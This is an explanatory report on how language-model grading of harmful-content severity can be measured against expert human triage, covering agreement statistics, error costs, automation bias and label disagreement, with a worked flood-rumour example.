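# Evaluating language-model assessments of harmful content against expert human triage

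## How harmful content is triaged and where language models come in

Triage is the sorting of incoming items by how urgently each one needs a person's attention. Hospitals triage patients, and teams that deal with harmful content triage posts, messages and reports. More of these arrive in a day than a team can read carefully, and a few will lead to someone getting hurt if they wait. UK-PHRST (2024), a British public-health team that deploys to disease outbreaks, uses the word for choosing which rumours and complaints to deal with first in an emergency. In this report, "analyst" means anyone who does this sorting and is trained to grade harmful content by written criteria, whether their job title is moderator, fact-checker, clinician or crisis monitor.

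The grade is a severity level, which is a step on an ordered scale of harm. A typical scale has four levels: low, medium, high and urgent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers reported harms from AI systems, has five, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". What people review first also depends on factors other than severity. Meta orders posts for human review by how likely they are to lead to harm, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break the rules. The *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, list nearly the same factors.

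Language models already do a good deal of this work. In 2025 they took over roughly half of the moderation requests that had gone to people at Meta, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) uses generative AI to find the most harmful claims online. According to a newsletter of the International Fact-Checking Network, its system weighs how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents about 1,600 reported AI incidents that a language-model pipeline has sorted by risk and severity.

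### What an analyst does with one post

For example, during a flood, a river has been rising since morning and police have closed the road beside it. Someone posts that the road is open again, the police have gone, and people should leave now. Nobody at the monitoring desk knows whether this is true.

*Managing Misinformation in a Humanitarian Context* (Fluck, 2019) describes the next steps in practice. It is a manual for Internews, the media nonprofit that began tracking rumours in Liberia during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Someone first logs the rumour in its original language, with the place and a detailed account of what was said. A data analyst then tags it by sector, topic, type and sensitivity. Fluck leaves the tagging to the analyst so that the people who collect rumours can hold a conversation instead of ticking boxes. The analyst then weighs how likely people are to believe the rumour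 against the damage it could do if they did.

Fluck gives five questions for assessing the damage a rumour could do: could it harm the community or promote risky behaviour, make a group a target, endanger staff, keep people away from services, or hurt an organisation's reputation? The answer to the first question is clearly yes for the road post, because anyone who acts on it may drive into moving water, and one yes of that kind is enough.

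According to Fluck, the number of people repeating a rumour is a poor guide to its severity. In Greece, a single refugee saying that the Bulgarian border was open could be enough to send hundreds of people running towards it. This is in slight tension with Meta's use of sharing speed, although the two are compatible if speed is used only to choose between posts that are already dangerous. In *Rumor Risk Assessment for Crisis Communicators*, Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues (2022) give a longer set of questions about what makes a rumour take hold: whether it arrives while everyone is waiting for an official announcement, whether it comes with a photo or a first-hand account, whether it stirs anger, and whether it has spread beyond its first community. They wrote these questions for American elections, so some need adapting, but the one about waiting for officials fits a flood very well.

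The team checks the claim only after grading the post. Fluck's minimum is two reliable sources before the team publishes an answer, and that can take hours. The grade can't wait that long, so it is based on how soon a person needs to deal with the post, not on whether the claim is true. The road post deserves an urgent grade at four o'clock even if the team learns at six that the police really had reopened the road.

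A second analyst may disagree and grade the post high, noting that it has three shares and that the police account still lists the road as closed. Adjudication settles such a disagreement through discussion or a senior reviewer's decision. It is expensive, and large platforms try hard to avoid needing it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE*, a paper on a small content-labelling model, that platforms write frontline policies as black-and-white rules and mostly forbid reviewers to use discretion, so that hundreds or thousands of people will make the same decision. The rules often include instructions on when to escalate, but the teams that handle escalations are slow and can review only a tiny fraction of decisions.

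### How a model makes the same assessment

Platforms automated this kind of work before language models, and have used machine-learning classifiers since around 2016, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. A classifier learns a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, so a change of policy requires new labels and new training. A language model can instead take the policy as input along with each post.

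The notation in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) is compact. The input is

$$q = \operatorname{concat}(I, P, C),$$

where $I$ is the task instruction, $P$ the written policy and $C$ the content. The model, whose trained weights are $\theta$, then gives a probability to each label that the policy defines:

$$P_\theta(y = y_i \mid q), \qquad i = 1, \dots, K.$$

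The paper uses $K = 2$ labels, violation and no violation; a scale of four severity levels would have $K = 4$. The model outputs a label, the probability of that label, and a passage of reasoning. The probability is the weight that the model puts on the label in its own output, so a value of 0.9 doesn't by itself mean that nine in ten such grades are right. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderation models were overconfident, particularly on content unlike their training data.

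OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes a model that labels text under whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy include an instruction, definitions of terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and short borderline examples of each. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the company warns against words such as "generally" and "usually". Under such a policy, the model would grade the road post as urgent and output the number of the rule on unconfirmed travel advice, a stated confidence, and a one-sentence rationale, perhaps that the post urges people onto a road that police had closed for flooding.

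OpenAI's sample spam policy has rising severity levels, with escalation to a person at the highest. Its rule for doubtful cases is to lower the severity by one level and seek clarification. That seems reasonable for spam, but if a team triaging posts about a flood used the same rule, it would lower the severity of posts that arrive before the facts are known. Starbird and colleagues list that uncertainty as a reason for more concern.

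Systems differ in when they produce the reason for a grade. OpenAI's model reasons first and then gives the label. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked for the explanation in a further turn, after the model had given its decision, along with verbatim quotes from the policy. An explanation written after the decision may be a good argument for the grade and still reveal little about how the model arrived at it. The quotes are more useful to an analyst with little time, since a text search shows whether the policy contains them.

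When the policy is in the prompt, a desk can change its criteria and apply them within hours. However, *Case as Judge* (2026) emphasises that small changes in the prompt's wording or layout can also change the decision on the same post.

In practice, the language model rarely works alone. OpenAI first passes content through small classifiers that need little compute, and sends the model only what looks relevant to a priority risk. It acknowledges in its guide that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on the classifier's own task. Human reviewers come after the model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes the model as a triage assistant that points the reviewer to the relevant clause, with human effort reserved for cases that require judgement.

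The grades can also be counted to track trends. Fluck suggests a simple dashboard of topics and trends, and a model can produce the counts with almost no extra work, such as how many posts today are urgent or about roads compared with yesterday. Ofcom recommends that large or multi-risk services establish a baseline for how often each kind of illegal content occurs and use it to spot unusual increases. MIT similarly uses its classified incidents to track yearly trends, including a growing share of fraud and scams between 2021 and 2025. An error in one grade therefore misplaces a post in the queue and also skews a count that somebody may act on.

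### One desk, one day

The rest of this report uses the same hypothetical example of a monitoring desk that receives 10,000 posts a day, 100 of them truly urgent. A language model flags 80 of those 100 as urgent, along with 200 posts that aren't.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | All posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,700 | 9,720 |
| All posts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

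Four quantities follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent posts that the model flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent posts that the model leaves unflagged: 9,700 / 9,900, or about 98%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly urgent: 80 / 280, or about 29%.
- Prevalence is the share of all posts that are truly urgent: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.

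The 20 missed posts are under-triage (a grade below the right one) and the 200 false alarms are over-triage.

It may look odd that a model with 98% specificity is wrong about seven of every ten posts it flags. The reason is the size of the two groups: 2% of 9,900 is a bigger number than 80% of 100. Written with $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $p$ for prevalence,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1 - c)(1 - p)},$$

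so precision depends on the day's content as well as on the model. Suppose the flood worsens and 200 of the 10,000 posts are urgent, while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay exactly as they were. It now flags 160 urgent posts and about 198 others, 358 in all. Precision has risen to about 45% with no improvement in the model. The dashboard, meanwhile, has gone from 280 flags to 358, a rise of 28%, on a day when the number of urgent posts doubled.

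Accuracy, the share of all posts that the model classifies correctly, is close to useless at this prevalence because a program that never flags anything would score 99%, higher than the model's 97.8%.

Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) use "prevalence" in a different sense from the desk's, to mean the likelihood that someone sees a violating post that the company missed. Because Meta's measure is based on views, a single viral post can change it a lot, but the same post would barely change the desk's prevalence, which is a share of items.

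### What to hold a grade to

The table assumes that we know which 100 posts are urgent, but a real triage desk has only reference labels, which are the grades used to score the model's grades, whatever their source. The ground truth is whether a post is actually urgent, and it may be unknown when the analyst writes the label. Suppose the analysts wrongly labeled 20 of the 200 "false alarms" as not urgent. Then there were 120 urgent posts that day, and the model caught 100 of them. Its sensitivity rises to about 83% and its precision to about 36%, even though its grades haven't changed.

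A score is only as meaningful as the reference it is measured against, and there is no settled choice of reference. Ofcom recommends that large or multi-risk services set accuracy targets for their moderation decisions and measure their performance against them, but the recommendation doesn't define what makes a decision accurate.

A model's grade can be judged against three main standards, which can give different results for the road post. Suppose five trained analysts grade it, three as urgent and two as high. The first standard is the grade they agree on after adjudication. If they settle on urgent, a model that also graded the post urgent is right. The second is the spread of their grades, so the reference is the three-to-two split and a good model is about as divided as the analysts were. The third is what later happened, that is, whether the road was under water and whether anyone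 drove into it, which nobody can look up until the flood is over.

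## The case for trained analysts as the standard

Defenders of the first standard, the grade that trained analysts agree on, argue that "urgent" is a category defined by a written policy, as a foul is defined by the rules of football. In their view, the people who have learned the policy and apply it all day are best placed to judge whether a post is urgent. This is their reply to the obvious objection that five analysts can agree and still be wrong about a danger.

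Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive labelling. The owner of a dataset picks one view of what counts as harmful, writes it into guidelines, and asks annotators to apply it regardless of their own views. To test how much the guidelines matter, the researchers split 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines, 72.5% in the group with only a short definition of hate speech, and 73.9% in the group that answered from personal feeling. The short definition did not improve agreement, and the annotators who had it seem to have relied on their own views.

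Detailed rules also let other people challenge a grade. If two analysts apply the same policy and disagree, either one of them misread it or the policy has a gap, and a desk can fix either problem. A supervisor can ask an analyst to defend a grade, and retrain one who can't. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label rests on, because most projects lose that link. A desk that kept this record could compare the analyst's rule with the rule number in the model's output, and catch a model that grades the road post urgent for the wrong reason.

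The last argument for trained analysts is that the desk has to grade the road post before the facts are in. Hospitals have the same problem. According to *Pediatric emergency triage systems*, no gold standard exists for how urgent a patient really was, so researchers validate triage either against stand-ins such as admission, intensive care and death, or against a reference set by experts. Only the experts are available on the day, because the stand-ins aren't known until later.

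The case for trained analysts is weakest where the policy is bad, because well-trained analysts will consistently repeat the mistakes in it. But those mistakes are at least written in a document that people can read and change.

### What expert criteria contain

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries about how they choose which claims to check. All 23 prioritized claims that could cause physical harm. But few had a systematic way of choosing, and most described deciding case by case, often in a group chat with colleagues.

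The researchers used the interviews, earlier taxonomies and a series of workshops to develop a questionnaire called FABLE, after its five dimensions. The table gives one question from each dimension, with an answer for the road post.

| Dimension | A claim is more harmful the more it... | One of the questions | The road post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fragmentation | damages trust within a society over time | Does it question the functioning of public institutions? | No |
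| Actionability | spurs people to directly harmful acts | Does it include an explicit call to action? | Yes, "leave now" |
| Believability | convinces a particular community | Is good public information refuting it missing? | Partly: the police account lists the road as closed, but may be out of date |
| Likelihood of spread | reaches more people and places | Do the people spreading it have a broad reach? | No, it has three shares |
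| Exploitativeness | plays on people's fears or weaknesses | Does it introduce fear or unease? | A little |

An analyst who added up these answers would give the post a middling grade. That would be a bad mistake, because the one clear yes is about people driving into moving water. Sehat and colleagues designed FABLE to avoid this. It produces no single ranking of urgency, and one of the experts who reviewed it warned against summing the dimensions. Sehat and colleagues compare a post claiming that vaccinated women can't get pregnant with a politician's accusation of sexual assault against a rival. Both are likely to spread and neither calls for action. The vaccine claim may be more believable, but the accusation does more to fragment a society, so which comes first depends on how an organisation weighs believability against fragmentation.

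The policy could also include some of that weighing. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2025) gave 16 fact-checkers a prototype with sliders for weighting factors such as likely harm and public interest. They found that the fact-checkers implicitly followed a hierarchy of factors. A desk could write down its own hierarchy, such as physical danger first and spread second. Liu and colleagues also call these judgements subjective and even personal, so there will be some disagreement among experts under any policy.

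FABLE describes well what experts look at, but it is weaker evidence that looking at those things puts content in the right order. Only four experts reviewed the questionnaire, and Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that this validation isn't robust. What fact-checkers choose to check also depends partly on factors unrelated to severity, such as how hard the claim is to verify, whether a fact-check would give it more publicity, and which topics a partner platform pays for. A log of what a team worked on is therefore a poor source of reference labels, and the desk has to ask its analysts to rate severity separately.

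### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of posts on which the model and the analysts give the same grade. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of posts that the analysts put at level $i$ and the model at level $j$, then

$$P_o = \sum_i p_{ii}.$$

Percent agreement is worth reporting because it is easy to read. But when the analysts' grades are taken as the truth, it equals accuracy, so the program that never flags anything again scores higher (99%) than the desk's model (97.8%).

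Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that would arise if the two raters had nothing in common except how often they use each grade:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_i a_i m_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of posts that the analysts put at level $i$, and $m_i$ is the model's share. The analysts call 1% of posts urgent and the model flags 2.8%, so

$$P_e = 0.01 \times 0.028 + 0.99 \times 0.972 \approx 0.9626,$$

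$$\kappa = \frac{0.978 - 0.9626}{1 - 0.9626} \approx 0.41.$$

Two raters who placed their flags at random would agree on 96.3% of the posts. The model improves on that by about 1.5 percentage points out of a possible 3.7. For the program that flags nothing, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 0.99, so kappa is 0.

This happens with real models too. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compares the annotations of three language models pair by pair. In one category, Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of items with a kappa of 0.000, while Olmo and Qwen agreed on 96.24% with a kappa of 0.375. The two pairs are almost indistinguishable by percent agreement. A kappa of exactly zero would result if one model gave every item the same label.

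Kappa suits two raters and categories with no order. With four severity levels it has an obvious flaw, which is that grading an urgent post low counts the same as grading it high. Weighted kappa fixes this by giving each kind of disagreement its own penalty $w_{ij}$. The quadratic version squares the distance between the grades:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, a_i m_j}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2},$$

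where $K$ is the number of levels. On a four-level scale, a miss by three levels costs nine times as much as a miss by one. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool*, which compares a triage tool with routine ambulance triage in Poland, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, prefers quadratic weights because moving a patient from red to yellow is less serious than moving one from red to green.

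Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, and it doesn't require every analyst to grade every post, which makes it the natural choice for a desk that works in shifts. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two grades of the same post, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the whole pool. Disagreement can be scored as 0 or 1 for unordered categories, or as a squared distance for severity levels. Kappa uses each rater's rate of flagging separately, while alpha pools the rates. With two raters the results are usually close, and alpha for the desk's day is also about 0.41. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses quadratic kappa to compare each pair of experts and to compare the model with the median expert, and it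 uses alpha for whole groups.

People often translate these numbers into words using bands from Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The desk's model barely reaches the moderate band. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary.

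### Why kappa changes when the model doesn't

Take the same model and test it on 10,000 posts of which half are urgent. It still catches 80% of urgent posts, so it flags 4,000 of the 5,000, and it still flags about 2% of the rest, or 101 posts. Percent agreement falls from 97.8% to 89.0%. Chance agreement falls much further, to 50%, and kappa rises to

$$\kappa = \frac{0.890 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.78.$$

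A vendor that tests a model on a balanced set can honestly report "substantial" agreement, even if the desk finds barely moderate agreement when it tests the same model on its own stream.

Critics take this as a reason to drop kappa. When violations are rare, a few disagreements can lower the score sharply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaviour by coding agents, reports kappas below zero between model judges and human annotators, and attributes them largely to this effect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem begins when one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases, and at the desk the figure is 99%.

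The repair that critics most often propose is AC1, from the statistician Kilem Gwet. He assumes that a rater is certain about some items and flips a fair coin on the others, so that agreement by luck can happen only where somebody flipped a coin. His estimate of that luck is $\gamma$:

$$AC_1 = \frac{P_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. The idea has some appeal. Two careful analysts who each leave 99% of posts unflagged have read those posts, and it's strange to put nearly all of their agreement down to chance. AC1 is also in current use. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out altogether because its test sets are deliberately skewed. It reports AC1 and raw agreement instead, along with a simpler corrected measure called PABAK, which for two categories is twice the raw agreement minus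 one.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, raise an objection that looks decisive, at least for triage. They point out that $\gamma$ is the probability that two independent raters disagree, which shrinks as a category gets rarer. For a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises where agreement is easiest to get. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80% of them, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

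The same happens with the desk's data, where AC1 is 0.977 for the model and 0.990 for the program that flags nothing, and PABAK is 0.956 and 0.980. Like percent agreement, both measures wrongly rank the program, which misses every urgent post, above the model, which catches 80 of them.

AC1 also tends to be higher than kappa on the same data, so kappa's verbal bands don't apply to it. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of raters, and interprets the difference as a move from moderate to substantial agreement. Vach and Gerke reject that interpretation, and so does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, even though it counts AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage.

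Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, take a different way out. They work at Meta, and they argue that once you accept a set of labels as the truth, correcting for chance is beside the point. They recommend Youden's J,

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

or balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks models identically. J is 0.78 for the desk's model and 0 for the program that flags nothing, whatever the share of urgent posts. (On a half-urgent test set, kappa and J are the same number, which is where the 0.78 above came from.) It also has a direct meaning for anyone who counts flags. When the true number of urgent posts changes, the number of flags changes by J times as much. In the worsening flood there were 100 more urgent posts, and the dashboard rose by 78.

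J also has a limitation for triage, because it doesn't reflect the number of false alarms. A model that caught 90 of the 100 urgent posts and flagged 10% of everything else would have a J of 0.80, slightly better than the desk's model, but would send analysts 990 false alarms a day instead of 200. Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different language models misbehave, which doesn't require anyone to read the flagged items, whereas someone at the desk has to read them.

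Vach and Gerke argue that any reasonable measure of agreement has to depend on prevalence, and that seems right. Kappa is fine as long as it doesn't travel alone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) publishes alpha, kappa and raw agreement together for this reason. For triage, a reader also needs the following:

- the full table of counts, from which anyone can work out the rest
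- the share of urgent posts in the test set, and how it compares with the desk's normal stream
- sensitivity and specificity for urgent posts
- precision, recalculated for the share of urgent posts that the desk really sees
- kappa or alpha among the analysts themselves on the same posts

Kappa is most useful for the last comparison, between analysts. Sensitivity and specificity don't apply there because no analyst is the reference for another. The prevalence problem mostly cancels out because the model and the analysts rate the same posts. A model with a kappa of 0.41 looks poor if the analysts reach 0.85 with each other, but rather good if they reach 0.45.

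### When one error costs more than another

Grading on four levels raises another problem that none of these statistics solves. Suppose the analysts and two models grade the same 100 posts.

| Analysts' grade | A: low | A: medium | A: high | A: urgent | B: low | B: medium | B: high | B: urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (40) | 30 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
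| Medium (30) | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| High (20) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Urgent (10) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Both models match the analysts on 80 posts, and unweighted kappa is 0.72 for A and 0.71 for B. But A over-triages 19 posts and under-triages one, while B over-triages one and under-triages 19, including six of the ten posts the analysts rated urgent.

Quadratic kappa makes it worse. B scores higher, at 0.89 to A's 0.85, and both count as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch bands. Four of A's errors raise a low post by two levels, which mostly wastes an analyst's time, but squaring the distance makes them half of A's total penalty. B's errors are all one level, including the six that matter most. In *Comment on Alquraini et al*, Mirhaghi (2015) makes this complaint about hospital triage, arguing that weighted kappa badly understates one-level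 disagreements and so overstates how reliable a scale is.

The fix is to write down what each error costs and add up the costs. The desk might use this table, where 1 is roughly the trouble of reading a post sooner than necessary:

| Analysts' grade | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Model: urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
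| Urgent | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Model A's errors received a total penalty of 43, with 23 for over-triage and 20 for the one urgent post it graded high. Model B's received 165, with 1 for over-triage and 164 for under-triage.

These error weights are invented, and a desk could choose them to suit the model it already likes, so it should fix them before the test. It should also check how much the weights can change before the result does, which in this case is a lot. If every error counted as 1 per level in either direction, B would win with the lower total, 20 to 24. A wins once an under-triage error counts more than about 1.2 times as much per level as an over-triage error. A desk can therefore choose between these two models without settling whether a missed urgent post is worth 20 or 200 false alarms.

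The same check shows why the program that flags nothing scored higher on accuracy. It makes 100 errors a day and the desk's model makes 220, so it looks better if all errors count equally. The model is better if missing an urgent post is more than 2.5 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Over-triage, or grading too many patients as urgent, can mean long waits for those who really are, as *Pediatric emergency triage systems* notes, and the same applies to a queue of posts. *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* compares several methods for sorting casualties after a disaster. PRIOR under-triaged 5.5% of patients and over-triaged 23.8%, while mSTaRT under-triaged 9.8% and over-triaged 15.3%. If you ignore how many levels each error spans, PRIOR is the better choice when under-triage is at least twice as harmful as over-triage. The paper's new method for bystanders had a kappa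 of 0.469, not far below mSTaRT's 0.574, but its sensitivity was only 0.59, compared with 0.98 for mSTaRT.

A desk that wants a single statistic can use weighted kappa with its own penalties instead of squared distances. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* does something similar, with the largest penalty for disagreements at the most urgent levels. The total penalty is easier to explain to a manager, though, and it doesn't shift with chance agreement.

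### Labels the model hasn't influenced

All of this assumes that the analysts' grades are their own. Grades collected by showing analysts the model's grade and asking for a correction aren't fit for testing the model. This method is tempting because it looks faster and the software often works that way already.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of showing people a model's suggestions in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who tagged quotations from community conversations by theme. When workers saw no suggestions, a majority of five gave 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had given. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's measured F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags were identical.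 The workers who saw suggestions also agreed with each other more, which made their labels look more reliable, but they weren't any faster.

Suppose that on the desk's day, analysts see the model's grade first and accept it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. They now call 100 of the 200 false alarms urgent, and they record 10 of the 20 urgent posts the model missed as not urgent. Measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 95%, precision from 29% to 64%, and kappa from 0.41 to 0.76.

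Trained analysts are probably less prone than crowdworkers to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. All four used domain experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker than that of the other six.

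Trained experts can still be swayed by an AI's suggestions, however. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but all of them relied on it more under time pressure, which is common at a monitoring desk during a surge.

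The experts were also more accurate overall with the AI's help, so assisted grades may well be better for deciding what to do about a post. They are still the wrong reference for scoring the model, because their remaining errors are disproportionately ones the model made, which the test is supposed to find.

The remedy is blind, independent labelling. Each analyst grades the post without seeing the model's grade or a colleague's, and the desk saves these first grades before adjudication. The analyst can then look at the model's answer and change the grade that goes into the queue, as long as the saved grade stays the same. The desk also has to mix in posts that the model didn't flag, because analysts who know that the model flagged every post have effectively seen its grade.

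## The case for treating analysts' disagreement as information

Analysts' first grades for the same post often differ. Adjudication replaces them with one grade before anyone scores the model. Some people object to this step and would rather use the spread of grades as the standard, because they think many posts have no single correct grade.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why this happens. A task is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. The road post has both problems. Nobody at the desk can tell whether its author watched the police leave or is guessing, and the policy may not say how likely harm must be before "high" becomes "urgent". In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating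 indeterminacy, meaning that one careful person may find several ratings reasonable.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five analysts grade three posts from the flood, and the desk takes the majority grade as the reference label.

| Post | Urgent | High | Majority label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family stranded on a roof | 5 | 0 | Urgent |
| Road is open again | 3 | 2 | Urgent |
| Tap water is unsafe | 2 | 3 | High |

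The road post now has the same label as the post about the family on the roof and a different label from the tap water post, although the analysts' votes on it were closer to their votes on the tap water post. A model gets the same penalty for grading the road post high as for grading the family post high.

The label also depends on who was working. If 60% of all the analysts who might have been on shift would call the road post urgent, the chance that a random panel of five returns a majority for urgent is

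$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68.$$

So about one panel in three would have made "high" the correct answer.

To score a model against the spread, the desk needs the model's probability for each grade. Suppose one model gives the road post 60% urgent and 40% high, and another gives it 99% and 1%. Both choose urgent, so a majority label can't distinguish them. A common measure that can is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

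$$D = \sum_i h_i \ln \frac{h_i}{m_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the share of analysts who chose grade $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's probability for it. $D$ is 0 for the first model and about 1.18 for the second, which was far too sure.

The spread can also change what the desk does. Under the error penalties in the previous section, grading a post high when an analyst says urgent carries a penalty of 20, and the opposite error carries a penalty of 1. Two analysts graded the tap water post urgent and three graded it high, so a grade of high has a total penalty of 40 and a grade of urgent has a total of 3. A desk that accepts those penalties should put the post in the urgent queue even though most of its analysts said high.

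In practice, five analysts are too few to measure the spread of opinion well. If three of five call a post urgent, that result is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all analysts calling it urgent. The approach works better over hundreds of posts than on any one of them.

### When the split follows politics

If analysts disagreed only because of random carelessness, the disagreement would be spread evenly across them. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in how people disagree. They built USE24-XD, a dataset of nearly 100,000 X posts about the 2024 American election, and had 34 crowdworkers label 1,000 of them. Three workers marked whether each of these posts contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire.

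Political ideology had its largest effect on speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). The value was 0.17 for hate speech, a label that workers further to the right used more often, and 0.06 for conspiracy. Wang and colleagues describe the demographic effects as generally small.

Even that may be too confident, because only six of the 34 workers called themselves conservative and only three were Republicans, so one or two people with unusual habits could look like a political group. The significance tests cover about 3,000 labelling assignments, but each worker supplied roughly 88 of them, and assignments from the same person aren't independent. The workers also had only brief definitions, which did not improve agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Trained analysts with a detailed policy would probably divide less along political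 lines. Still, the result is a reason for a desk to check whether its majority judgment depends on which analysts are on shift.

Human agreement in the same dataset can easily look higher than it is. Wang and colleagues compare an average alpha of 0.70 among models with 0.62 among people, but both figures come from the combinations with the highest agreement. Across all groups of workers, average alpha was between 0.11 and 0.21 in four of the five categories.

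### Two experts as the pass mark

Many evaluations use disagreement among experts as a baseline, and a model passes if it matches the experts' level of agreement. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot of this kind, which tested whether language models can classify reported AI incidents as consistently as people.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the raw reports of 10 incidents. They worked independently, with the same instructions as the models, and used no outside information. They classified each incident by the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the broad domain of risk and a narrower subdomain. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. MIT used these labels to score Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using, and seven possible replacements.

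Before the discussion, the reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the AI Act level. With the original prompts, several models met or beat the reviewers' baseline on harm severity, cause and domain. On subdomain, the models that fell short missed the baseline by about one incident. The AI Act level was much harder for the models, and four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

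Beating the severity baseline of 0.31 proves little, because it shows only that a model is roughly as close to the consensus as two people were who often disagreed about how serious the harm was. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that beat the baseline by the widest margins, but it was also the least consistent model in the pilot. When MIT ran each model three times on every incident, Haiku repeated its own answers only 69% of the time on average across the five classifications, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

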